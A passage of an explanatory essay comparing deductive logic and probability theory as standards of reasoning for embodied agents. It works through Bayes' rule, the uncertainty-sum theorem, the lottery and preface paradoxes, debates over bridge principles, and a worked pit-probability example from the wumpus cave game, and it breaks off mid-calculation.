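# Logic and Probability as Models of Reasoning for Agents Acting Under Uncertainty

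## The question and the terms it needs

Deductive logic studies what must be true if certain premises are true. Probability theory uses numbers from 0 to 1 to express how likely or how credible something is. Philosophers, statisticians and researchers in artificial intelligence use both as models of reasoning, but they have long disagreed about which of them, alone or together, sets the right standard for an agent that must act before it knows enough. The rivalry is fairly recent. George Boole, whose algebra became the basis of modern propositional logic, treated the two subjects in a single book in 1854, and van Benthem, in *Against All Odds*, names Mill, Bolzano and Peirce as other logicians of that century who treated them together. He dates the separation of probability from logic to Gottlob Frege's *Begriffsschrift*, the 1879 work that began modern mathematical logic.

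At 9:45 in the morning the sky clouds over, and a woman about to leave on foot must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She knows that it cannot rain by ten unless clouds come first. *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003) uses a similar example to distinguish deduction from what Jaynes calls plausible reasoning. If the sky had stayed clear, she could have deduced that it would not rain by ten, but now that clouds have come, she cannot deduce whether it will. If she reasons with probabilities, she can assign a probability to rain, raise it because of the clouds, and weigh the risk of getting soaked against the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella. To estimate that probability, she has about a minute to combine the darkness of the clouds, last night's forecast and her memory of similar mornings.

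### Statements and valid arguments

In logic, a statement is a sentence with a definite meaning that is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. Jaynes gives the example "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", which the evidence may never settle. His opinion that Beethoven's music has the better sustained quality is not a statement in this sense, because it is too vague to be simply true or false.

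A valid argument is one whose premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an example: if it will rain tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; therefore I will get wet. The argument is valid even if tomorrow turns out dry, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The woman at the door is tempted by a different argument: if it rains by ten, clouds come before ten; clouds have come before ten; therefore it will rain by ten. This argument is invalid because on a cloudy, dry morning both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

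Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It treats each statement as a single unit and ignores its internal structure. In this logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This rule makes the getting-wet argument valid, and the argument stays valid if any other two statements replace the ones about rain and wetness.

Propositional logic can't show why the schoolbook argument about Socrates is valid: all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal. It represents the argument as "a; b; therefore c", with three unrelated letters, so a and b could be true while c is false. Predicate logic adds symbols for objects, for their properties and relations, and for "all" and "some". The first premise becomes "for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal", and the conclusion follows. Predicate logic also handles relations between several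 objects. If one key opens every door in a building, then every door has a key that opens it. The reverse argument is invalid, because each door might have its own key. Much of the disagreement over whether probability "extends logic" depends on which of these two logics a writer means.

### The axioms of probability

Mathematicians usually define probabilities over sets of outcomes, as Andrei Kolmogorov did in 1933. The same theory works directly with statements, and that version makes the comparison with logic easier. Write P(A) for the probability of a statement A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the axioms in this form:

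1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every statement A.
2. Normalization: if T is a logical truth, then P(T) = 1.
3. Additivity: if A and B are logically incompatible, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

"It will rain or it will not rain" is a logical truth, and its two halves cannot both be true, so P(rain) + P(no rain) = 1. Someone who assigns rain a probability of 0.2 must therefore assign no rain 0.8. Similar reasoning shows that no probability can exceed 1 and that logically equivalent statements always have the same probability.

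Two of the three axioms, normalization and additivity, use the notions of logical truth and logical incompatibility, respectively. *Logic and Probability* rightly concludes that probability theory in this sense presupposes classical logic. It also rightly notes, without contradiction, that the axioms hold when every true statement has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so ordinary true-or-false logic is the extreme case of a theory that also covers everything in between.

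However, anyone whose probabilities obey normalization must give probability 1 to every logical truth, including those whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to read. This seems to require knowing every logical consequence of what one believes, an ability that philosophers call logical omniscience and that no person or machine has.

The axioms also leave most starting probabilities open. They constrain how an agent's probabilities fit together, but the only values they fix are 1 for logical truths and 0 for contradictions. Starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 for rain both satisfy the axioms.

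### Learning from evidence

The conditional probability of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

The idea is to set aside every possibility in which B is false and ask what share of the remaining probability belongs to A. Multiplying out the ratio gives P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Swapping the letters gives P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A). The two right-hand sides are therefore equal, and dividing by P(B) produces Bayes' rule:

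P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Here P(A) is the prior, the credence in A before learning the evidence B. P(B | A) is the likelihood, the probability of B if A is true. P(A | B), on the left, is the posterior. Conditionalization means replacing the old credence in A with this posterior after learning B.

Suppose the woman on the morning walk has a prior of 0.2 for rain by ten. Rain requires clouds, so the probability of clouds given rain is 1. Suppose also that a quarter of her rainless mornings cloud over. The total probability of clouds is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and her posterior for rain after seeing clouds is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the sky had stayed clear, the same rule would have given a posterior of 0, matching the deduction that without clouds there is no rain.

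To decide whether to take the umbrella, she needs to know how much she minds each outcome as well as the posterior. Suppose carrying the umbrella causes her one unit of annoyance and a soaking causes four. Before the clouds came, the expected annoyance of going without it was 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the one unit from carrying it, so she would have left it at home. Now the expected annoyance is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she should take it. *Quantifying Uncertainty*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes decision theory as this combination of probability theory and utility theory, where utility measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent.

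They also warn against reading a conditional probability as a rule of deduction. In their example, a patient has a 0.2 probability of a cavity, which rises to 0.6 given a toothache. The dentist can conclude 0.6 from the toothache only if she knows nothing else relevant. If she has looked and found no cavity, the probability is 0 even with a toothache. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, but one more piece of evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion, so an agent has to condition on everything it has observed.

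### Credence and full belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Full belief is belief in a statement with no degree attached. Russell and Norvig describe an agent with only full beliefs as able to take a statement to be true, take it to be false, or have no opinion. An agent with credences can also believe the statement to any degree between 0 and 1.

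It will either rain by ten or it won't, and a credence of 0.5 does not make rain half true. In *Probability*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) explain that an intermediate number reflects the agent's ignorance of which is the case. "Probability" can also mean a physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay this year, or the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone thinks. Of these, credence bears most directly on action, because an agent can act only on its own information.

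People express full beliefs far more often than numerical credences, and the two are hard to relate. One old proposal, which van Benthem traces to Locke and Hume, is that believing something fully means having a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and two independent statements each have a credence of 0.92, the agent believes each statement but not their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.85. Philosophers usually assume that an ideal believer who believes two statements also believes their conjunction.

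All of this concerns how an agent should reason, rather than how people actually do, which is a question for experimental psychology. Jaynes says that his subject is "the normative principles of logic", and he does not try to reproduce the inconsistencies of human brains. Even if most people misjudge probabilities, that does not refute the axioms as a standard, just as mistakes in long division do not refute arithmetic. But this defence has limits, because it would be strange to recommend a standard that no physically possible agent could meet or even approach.

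### Lack of information and lack of computation

An embodied agent is part of the physical world, knows it only through limited and fallible senses, and must act in it. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. People and robots are both embodied and bounded, so it is easy to confuse the limits of their senses with the limits of their computation.

An embodied agent lacks information. Poole and Mackworth describe a delivery robot with noisy sensors, whose evidence is the pattern its sensor received. The robot may conclude from that pattern that a person is standing in front of it, but it could be wrong, and more computing power would not recover what the sensor missed. A chess player lacks computing power instead. She sees the whole board and knows every rule, so whether she can force a win already follows from what she knows, but in most positions she cannot work it out.

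*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to distinguish being unsure which world one is in from being unable to model even one world fully. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but for any given game he knows what each button press would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is too small to store even one complete and accurate model of it. In the textbook picture of Bayesian learning, an agent begins with all the possibilities and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. This picture suits Alexei well, but Demski and Garrabrant think Emmy will need some other kind of reasoning.

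Whether they are right is an open question, but the distinction affects how widely any argument for probability applies. The axioms were built for cases of missing information, such as not knowing whether clouds will bring rain. Taken literally, the axioms leave no room for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes, as when the chess player wonders whether she has a forced win.

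### Three claims

Writers who favour probability over logic tend to defend several positions at once. It helps to state them separately.

The insufficiency claim is that deduction alone cannot guide an agent that acts under uncertainty. The umbrella example supports it, as does Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi that must get a passenger to the airport. The taxi can deduce only that leaving 90 minutes early will work as long as the car doesn't break down, there is no accident on the bridge, no meteorite hits the car, and so on without end. The insufficiency claim does not specify a remedy. An agent might add probabilities, rules of thumb, or something else to its deductions.

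The extension claim is that probability theory is the one correct extension of logic to uncertain statements. Jaynes makes this claim when he calls the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference". It has two parts, that probability theory extends logic and that nothing else does so correctly. David Chapman disputes the first part in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness. He agrees that probability theory extends propositional logic and says this was known long before Jaynes. But he argues that it does not extend predicate logic, because by itself it cannot express relations among several objects.

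The exclusive claim is that only probabilistic reasoning suits embodied agents. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) came close to it, saying of the many schemes then used to handle uncertainty in AI that "probability is all that is needed". *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987) argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged anyone to find a task that a rival method does better. *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) had already answered no, on the ground that probability cannot describe vague events. Cheeseman and Lindley were both writing about the treatment of uncertainty, so their position is somewhat narrower than the exclusive claim, which would also leave an embodied agent no separate use for deduction. Jaynes does not go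 that far, since he considers deduction the proper method wherever there is enough information for it, and says that probability theory is not needed there.

A person can accept the insufficiency claim and reject the other two, as Chapman roughly does. He considers probability useful and doubts that its formal rivals achieve much in practice, but he denies that it is a complete theory of rationality. The extension claim also does not imply the exclusive claim, because the uniquely correct rules might require more computation than a bounded agent can perform, and a cruder method might then serve it better. The later sections therefore test the claims separately, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A mathematical proof from acceptable premises would do much to establish the extension claim. It could not establish the exclusive claim by itself, because that claim also depends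 on how well other methods work for machines with real sensors and limited time to compute.

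## What a valid argument guarantees when its premises are uncertain

The definition of a valid argument covers only the case in which the premises are true. Outside mathematics, people rarely know that their premises are true, so it matters what a valid argument guarantees when they are only probable. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates the problem with a student called John. A notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying to an appointment elsewhere, concludes that Dullard will lecture, and goes to the pub. His friend Mary objects that notices can be wrong and that Bright may have been lying, so the conclusion is less certain than either premise. She adds that a valid argument can lead from a million very probable premises to a conclusion that is certainly false, and decides that logic is useless for the uncertain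 information people actually have.

Mary is right about the million premises, but John has only two.

### Adding up the uncertainties

The uncertainty of a statement A is u(A) = 1 − P(A), where P(A) is its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Patrick Suppes with establishing this theorem in 1966. Ernest Adams later built a logic of probability around it. The proof needs only the axioms of probability.

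Start with an argument that has a single premise, A, and a conclusion, C. The possibilities in which C is true divide into those where A is also true and those where A is false:

P(C) = P(A and C) + P(not-A and C).

P(C) is the sum of P(A and C) and P(not-A and C). Because the argument is valid, A is never true without C, so P(A and C) equals P(A). P(not-A and C) cannot be negative, so P(C) ≥ P(A), and therefore u(C) ≤ u(A). For example, someone who recognizes that all squares have four sides would be incoherent if they thought an object was more likely to be square than to have four sides.

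Several premises become one if we join them with "and", so all we need to know is how uncertain the joint premise can be. "A and B" is false when at least one of the two statements is false. If we add the probability that A is false to the probability that B is false, we count the cases where both are false twice, and have to subtract them once:

u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) − P(not-A and not-B).

The last term is zero or more, so u(A and B) ≤ u(A) + u(B). We can then treat "A and B" as a single statement, join a further premise to it, and repeat the step for as many premises as the argument has. For a valid argument from A₁, …, Aₙ to C, the result is

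u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington uses a matchbox to show, without algebra, how the probabilities of the premises set a minimum probability for the conclusion. The box is 1 unit long, and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, lie lengthwise inside it. Their lengths total 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths represent the probabilities of two statements, the overlap represents the probability that both are true. If two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.7, and anything that follows from them also has a probability of at least 0.7.

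If John thinks each of his premises is 99% likely, he must think it at least 98% likely that Dullard will lecture. The probability is exactly 98% if he also rules out a joint lecture. Dullard will then fail to lecture only if neither man does, which makes the notice wrong, or if Bright lectures after all. These cases cannot both occur, and each has a probability of 1%. More generally, the bound is the best possible whenever the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, because some coherent set of credences makes the probability that the conclusion is false equal to the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

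Invalid arguments have no such guarantee. Edgington imagines someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. That person must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three are playing tennis, and the same percentages apply to Mary beating John and John beating Sue, nothing follows about Mary's match with Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if both predictions are right. Every invalid argument breaks the bound under some coherent credences, namely those that give a probability of 1 to a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

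The guarantee weakens as the number of uncertain premises grows. Ten premises with a probability of 0.99 each have a total uncertainty of 0.10, so their conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. A hundred such premises have a total uncertainty of 1, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0, which every probability satisfies. If the hundred premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If they are always true together or false together, it is 0.99. If exactly one is false in every case, but which one varies, it is 0. The length of the deduction makes no difference as long as it contains no mistakes, so a thousand-step proof from two premises has only the uncertainty of those two premises.

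The simple sum can also make the guaranteed probability lower than it needs to be. Consider an argument that a shop is open and that Ann or Bob is working there. The premises are that the shop is open (0.95), Ann is working (0.9), Bob is working (0.9) and it is sunny (0.7). Their uncertainties add up to 0.55, which guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 0.45. But the weather is irrelevant, and only one of Ann and Bob needs to be working. Adams's refinement of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also sets out, multiplies each premise's uncertainty by a weight that reflects how much the conclusion depends on it. The weight is 1 for a premise the argument cannot do without and 0 for an irrelevant one. The premises about Ann and Bob get a half each, because the argument remains valid without either one but not without both. The weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15,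 so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85.

### The lottery and the preface

The theorem concerns credences, and full beliefs raise a further problem, at least under the threshold rule. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. An agent who knows this has a credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose, so with a threshold of 0.95 she fully believes that it will. She believes the same of every other ticket. If she also believes the conjunction of these beliefs, she believes that all the tickets will lose, although she is certain that one will win. Henry Kyburg introduced this lottery paradox in 1961.

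David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, has the same structure without the artificial game. A careful author believes every claim in her book because she has checked each one. She also knows that careful authors make mistakes, and says in the preface that the book surely contains some. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to find one that she ought to give up. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that all of them are true is about 0.05. She should therefore be about 95% confident that the book contains an error, which is consistent with her high credence in each claim.

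Edgington thinks that only someone who accepts degrees of belief can explain both why conjunction seems harmless and why it goes wrong. Joining two beliefs adds too little uncertainty to notice, but joining 300 adds a lot.

Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up conjunction. His rational agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, but does not believe that they all will. Since she also believes that one ticket will win, her beliefs are inconsistent as a set. This looks disastrous in classical logic, because a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose someone accepts both that ticket 7 won and that ticket 7 did not win. From "ticket 7 won" it follows that either ticket 7 won or the moon is made of cheese. Since ticket 7 did not win, the moon is made of cheese. The definition of validity gives the same result, because contradictory premises cannot all be true, and so cannot all be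 true while the conclusion is false.

Kyburg's agent avoids inferring a contradiction because she never combines her beliefs. She may infer whatever follows from any one of them, and no single one is a contradiction. But this severely limits her reasoning, because most useful arguments have more than one premise. She may believe that it will rain, believe that if it rains she will get wet, and still not be entitled to believe that she will get wet.

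An agent who works with credences can combine premises freely without having to believe the arbitrary conclusions that inconsistent premises entail. The uncertainties of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so an argument that uses both as premises guarantees only that its conclusion has a probability of at least 0. The same holds for any inconsistent set of premises. They entail a contradiction, which has an uncertainty of 1, so by the theorem their uncertainties must total at least 1.

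*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* counts the loss of consistency and the loss of conjunction as serious drawbacks of the threshold rule. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory tries to keep both, along with coherent credences and a threshold. It requires that a rational agent's beliefs, taken together, stay more probable than not when she learns anything compatible with them. When there are finitely many possibilities, this means that each possibility her beliefs leave open must be more probable than all the possibilities they exclude put together.

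Suppose she has lost her keys. Her credences are 0.6 that they are in her coat, 0.3 that they are on her desk, 0.07 that they are in the car and 0.03 that they are somewhere else. "Coat or desk" passes the test, because even the desk, at 0.3, is more probable than the excluded places, which total 0.1. If she searches the coat and finds nothing, her credence in "coat or desk" falls from 0.9 to 0.75, still more than a half. Leitgeb sets the threshold at the probability of the strongest belief, here 0.9. Any statement about where the keys are that reaches 0.9 leaves open both the coat and the desk, so the conjunction of any such statements also reaches 0.9. With a threshold of 0.92, this no longer holds. "Coat, desk or car" has a probability of 0.97 and "coat, desk or somewhere else" has 0.93, but their conjunction, "coat or desk", has only 0.9.

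A drawback of the theory is that an agent's beliefs depend on how she divides up the possibilities, even when her credence that her lottery ticket will lose stays the same. If she distinguishes all 100 tickets, she cannot rule out any of them, because each is as likely to win as the others. She believes only that some ticket will win. But if she asks only whether her own ticket will win, the two possibilities have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and she may believe that it will lose.

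Staffel (2016) tests the theory against two further constraints. Many philosophers think it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, or to form an outright belief from statistics alone, however strongly they support it. Staffel doubts that any theory can satisfy both constraints if it depends only on the structure of an agent's credences and not on what the beliefs are about.

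For modest collections of very probable statements, a probability threshold for belief may be good enough. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, ask how probable each statement must be before a rational agent can believe the whole conjunction, and argue that high probability and conjunction do not always conflict. The uncertainty-sum theorem gives one answer. If each of a hundred statements has a probability of 0.999, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.90. An author with a threshold of 0.9 could therefore believe everything in a book of a hundred such claims, though very few authors are that reliable.

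### Harman's challenge

Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that logic is a theory of what follows from what, not a theory of good reasoning. Reasoning, as he uses the word, is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, by dropping some as well as adding others. Suppose a man believes that it rained overnight, and that if it rained overnight the street is wet. He opens the curtains and sees that the street is dry. The argument from his two beliefs to a wet street is still valid, but he would be foolish to accept its conclusion. He should give up one of the premises, and logic doesn't determine which.

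Harman has other reasons to deny that people should believe whatever follows from their beliefs. One is that they would fill their limited memory and time with useless beliefs. A person who believes that she is wearing blue socks could infer that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and infinitely many other such statements. Another is that the demand amounts to logical omniscience. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic and would therefore have to believe a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons.

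Harman thinks even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who discovers that her beliefs conflict may not know how to fix them and may not have time to work it out. He thinks she should sometimes live with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated, as most people sensibly do with philosophical paradoxes. A contradiction entails every proposition, but she shouldn't believe a proposition just because her contradictory beliefs entail it.

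In reply to Harman, John MacFarlane looked in 2004 for what he called bridge principles, which connect facts about what follows from what to norms about belief. They vary in three ways. A principle may say that an agent ought to do something, that she may do it, or only that she has a reason to. It may tell her to believe the conclusion, or only not to disbelieve it. And the "ought" can attach to different parts of the sentence, with large effects. Compare:

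- If you believe the premises, then you ought to believe the conclusion.
- You ought to see to it that, if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion.

The man at the window breaks the upper principle but satisfies the lower one if he drops his belief about the rain instead of coming to believe that the street is wet. As John Broome pointed out, the upper principle also has the absurd consequence that everyone ought to believe whatever they already believe, since every statement follows from itself. A third option applies the "ought" to each part separately, and all the combinations together make eighteen principles.

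None of the eighteen principles satisfies everybody. A principle that applies only to entailments the agent knows about doesn't require the impossible. But MacFarlane objects that people study logic to find out what they should have believed all along, and such a principle would free people who don't know the entailments from that obligation. The preface paradox is a problem for every strict version, because the author seems right not to believe the conjunction of her claims. MacFarlane accepts that the author's obligations conflict. A principle that gives her only a reason to believe the conjunction avoids the conflict, but it is too lenient on someone who accepts two premises and rejects their obvious conclusion.

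Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that the two sides have been talking past each other. A principle can guide a person who is deciding what to believe, set a standard for judging beliefs, or determine when to blame someone for believing badly. He gives the example of the utilitarian principle that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. This is often useless as practical guidance, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, but it could still be the correct standard for judging actions. In the same way, a proof too long for anyone to read is a good objection to a principle meant to guide people or determine when to blame them, but not to one meant only as a standard for judging beliefs.

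Hartry Field's bridge principle uses credences. If A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then the agent's credences (cr) ought to satisfy

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

This is the uncertainty-sum theorem rearranged as a rule for agents. If an agent has a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises, the rule requires a credence of at least 0.98 in the conclusion. For the 300 claims in the author's book, it sets no minimum, so it passes the test of the preface. It also allows for a change of mind, because an agent who finds the conclusion incredible can obey the rule by lowering her credence in a premise. If the rule applies only to credences she actually has, it doesn't oblige her to form opinions about socks and pigs either. But it still demands too much of anyone who uses it as guidance and cannot see that the premises entail the conclusion. Edgington meets the same difficulty with two statements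 whose equivalence nobody has discovered, and she sets it aside.

Harman would not have welcomed the move to credences, because he thought finite creatures could reason with probabilities only in very special cases. The memory and computation required can grow exponentially. He instead described reasoning as a search for the best overall explanation, with as few changes to existing beliefs as possible. Other writers have tried to describe changes of belief with richer logics, such as default rules that allow a conclusion until contrary information arrives. Harman's objection to probability is serious, but it concerns what people can calculate, so someone whose credences break Field's rule may still have made a mistake.

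Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any separate requirement to be consistent. He thinks someone who believes both a statement and its negation has gone wrong because the evidence cannot support both. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that logic could still constrain belief indirectly, through the evidence, since any evidence for a statement should also count in favour of whatever the statement entails. That is too strong if "count in favour" means raising the probability. Learning that an animal in a zoo cannot fly makes it more likely to be a penguin and less likely to be a bird, although every penguin is a bird. But "it is a bird" is at least as probable as "it is a penguin" both before and after the evidence arrives.

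### Whether full belief can explain action

If credences cause so much less trouble than full beliefs, one might ask what full beliefs are for. The usual answer is that people act on them. Edgington argues that full beliefs guide action poorly if a person can only believe a statement, disbelieve it, or do neither.

One sailor is almost certain that there will be no storm and takes his boat out. Another thinks it only slightly more likely than not that there will be no storm and stays ashore. If believing something means thinking it more likely than not, both sailors believe that there will be no storm, so their beliefs cannot explain why they act differently. A third sailor, who thinks a storm slightly more likely than not, doesn't share that belief, yet the second sailor's confidence is much closer to his than to the first sailor's.

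Raising the standard for belief doesn't solve the problem, because it can be sensible to act on a possibility without believing it. Edgington imagines that she needs stamps in a hurry and can go to either of two shops, equally far away in opposite directions. The wait is usually shorter at shop B, so she goes there. The choice is obviously sensible, but she is far from certain that shop B will be quicker today, so on a strict standard she neither believes nor disbelieves it. Or suppose that the only known treatment for her disease works 40% of the time and has no ill effects. She does not believe that it will cure her, but she has an excellent reason to take it.

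Someone who prefers full beliefs can reply that Edgington may not believe that shop B will be quicker, but she fully believes that it will *probably* be quicker, and this belief explains what she does. On this view, the degree is part of the statement she believes, not of her attitude towards it.

Edgington answers by asking what "probably" means in such a belief. It cannot mean "usually", because a person can believe that shop B is usually quicker while knowing that today it has a long queue. It could refer to a physical chance, such as a coin's 50% chance of landing heads, but people are also uncertain about matters that no longer involve chance, such as how a coin has already landed or who painted a picture. And whatever "it is probable that p" means, a person can be uncertain about that too. If she is only fairly confident that a coin is fair, the defender of full belief has to say that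 she fully believes it is probable that the coin is fair. She may be unsure of that as well, and then the defender needs another "probably". A credence stops the regress because it is a degree of confidence in the original statement, and she can have it without being certain of any statement about probability.

Adding more beliefs of the same kind does not answer her, but the argument is compatible with having full beliefs as well as credences. Leitgeb's agent has both, and can still use full beliefs to simplify a decision when small differences in credence would not change its outcome.

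Credences must also reflect how much more likely one outcome is than another. Edgington considers a flight that may arrive on time, arrive seriously late or crash. Two passengers could both rank these outcomes in that order, from most to least likely, but make different choices. One boards because she is almost certain of arriving on time and thinks a crash far less likely than a delay, while the other doesn't because he thinks each outcome only a little more likely than the next. Exact numbers for credences are an idealization, as they are when physicists measure lengths.

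Valid arguments constrain credences but don't determine them. Suppose the bolder sailor has a credence of 0.99 that the weather will be calm, the cautious one has 0.55, and both have 0.98 that the engine will hold. The bolder sailor must then have a credence of at least 0.97 that both things will happen, and the cautious one must have at least 0.53. Either man would be incoherent if he went lower without changing his other credences. Both sets of credences are coherent, so the sailors would have to check the sky and the forecast to find out whose estimate of the weather is better.

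## Why an agent in a partly known world needs degrees of belief

The two sailors have to decide whether to put out before they know what the weather will do. Looking at the sky will help them, but it won't prove anything about the afternoon. Embodied agents are often in this position, which suggests a general argument that deduction alone cannot guide them:

1. An embodied agent senses only part of its surroundings, and its senses make errors.
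2. The world changes, so what the agent knew an hour ago may no longer be true.
3. The agent often has to act before it can prove what its action will lead to.
4. Which action is best depends on how likely the possible outcomes are, as well as on how much each one matters.
5. Therefore the agent needs some way to treat one unproved possibility as more likely than another, and deduction alone does not supply it.

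Chiarandini's *Lecture 4 Uncertainty* uses slides by Russell and Norvig that apply similar reasoning to the trip to the airport. The traveller can't see the whole road, traffic reports are unreliable, and a tyre may go flat. A purely logical traveller must either assert something that may be false, such as "leaving 25 minutes ahead will get me there on time", or add many conditions to it, as the automated taxi had to. The slides give a probability of 0.70 of arriving on time when leaving 90 minutes ahead, 0.95 for 120 minutes, and 0.9999 for a full day. Deduction can't distinguish between these three plans, because it can't prove that any of them will work.

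In medicine, adding the missing conditions to a logical rule does not repair it. *Quantifying Uncertainty* illustrates this with the rule "if a patient has a toothache, she has a cavity". The rule is false because gum disease and abscesses also cause toothaches, and correcting it would require an almost endless list of other causes. Reversing the rule doesn't help, because some cavities cause no pain. Russell and Norvig give three reasons why such repairs fail: listing every exception is too much work, medical science has no complete theory, and even a doctor who knew all the rules would not have run every test on a particular patient.

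A logical agent can keep a list of every state the world might be in and prepare a plan that covers them all. But the plan then has to provide for every logically possible explanation of what the agent has sensed, however far-fetched. Sometimes no plan is sure to succeed, and the agent must act anyway.

Assuming the most likely state is no better. Poole and Mackworth's example in *Reasoning with Uncertainty* is a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If she assumes she won't have an accident, she won't bother with the belt, and if she assumes she will have one, she'll stay at home. She has a reason to wear the belt only if she thinks an accident is possible but unlikely.

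### Three squares in a cave

Russell and Norvig's main example comes from an old computer game in which an explorer searches a dark cave for gold. The cave is a four-by-four grid of squares. Each square except the starting one has a 0.2 probability of containing a bottomless pit, independently of the others, and the explorer feels a breeze in any square that shares a side with a pit. The game also has a monster called the wumpus, which the example leaves out.

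The explorer starts in the bottom left corner and feels no breeze, so she can deduce that the squares above and to the right are safe. She visits both and feels a breeze in each. Three unexplored squares now border the ones she has visited. Call them Upper (two above the start), Right (two to the right of the start) and Middle (diagonally next to the start). The breeze above the start must come from Upper or Middle, and the breeze to the right must come from Middle or Right.

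She can deduce that there is a pit in Middle, pits in both Upper and Right, or pits in all three, but not whether any particular one of these squares has a pit. Of the eight possible arrangements, the breezes rule out three: no pits at all, a pit only in Upper, and a pit only in Right. The other five have a total probability of 0.232, so conditionalizing on the breezes means dividing the probability of each by 0.232.

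| Upper | Middle | Right | Before the breezes | After the breezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | pit | – | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.55 |
| pit | – | pit | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| pit | pit | – | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| – | pit | pit | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| pit | pit | pit | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.03 |

Middle has a pit in four of the five arrangements, with a total of 0.200, so its probability of having a pit is 0.200 / 0.232, or about 0.86. Upper has a pit in three of the five, with a total of 0.072, so its probability is about 0.31. Right has the same probability as Upper, by symmetry. Middle is more likely to have a pit because a single pit there explains both breezes, while any other explanation needs two pits.

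She left the ten squares further away out of the calculation because they cannot affect the breezes she has felt. Otherwise, she would have had to add 4,096 terms to find the probability for Upper.

An explorer who can only deduce has no reason to prefer any of the three squares, and if she chooses at random, she dies about 49% of the time. An explorer who uses the probabilities avoids Middle and dies 31% of the time.

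The pit probability of 0.2 is one of the game's rules, but real caves have no such rule. *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* (2021) instead assumes that the same cave contains exactly three pits. Counting the possible arrangements then gives a pit probability of 66/76 (about 0.87) for Middle and 21/76 (about 0.28) for each of the other two squares. If pits are independent and equally likely in every square, Middle is the most dangerous of the three for any pit probability strictly between 0 and 1. But an explorer who has heard that pits form mainly along the walls might give Middle a prior of 0.01 and the other two 0.5 each. After the same breezes, the probability of a pit would then be only 0.04 in Middle, and 0.98 in each of Upper and Right.

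The essay notes that a defender of classical logic could object that such numbers come from the chosen model and are not knowledge about the world. It replies that deductions depend on a model too. If breezes could also come from cracks in the rock, the explorer could no longer deduce from a breeze that there is a pit nearby. The reply is fair, but the objection still has some force, because two explorers can agree on all the rules and still disagree about the prior.

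### From a probability to a choice

The probabilities tell the explorer which square is least dangerous, but not whether to enter it. In the usual scoring, finding the gold is worth 1,000 points, dying costs 1,000, and each step costs 1. Suppose she can also leave the cave with nothing, and ignore the cost of steps. If she enters a new square and survives, suppose she has a 60% chance of getting the gold and otherwise leaves safely, so surviving is worth 600 points on average. Her expected scores are:

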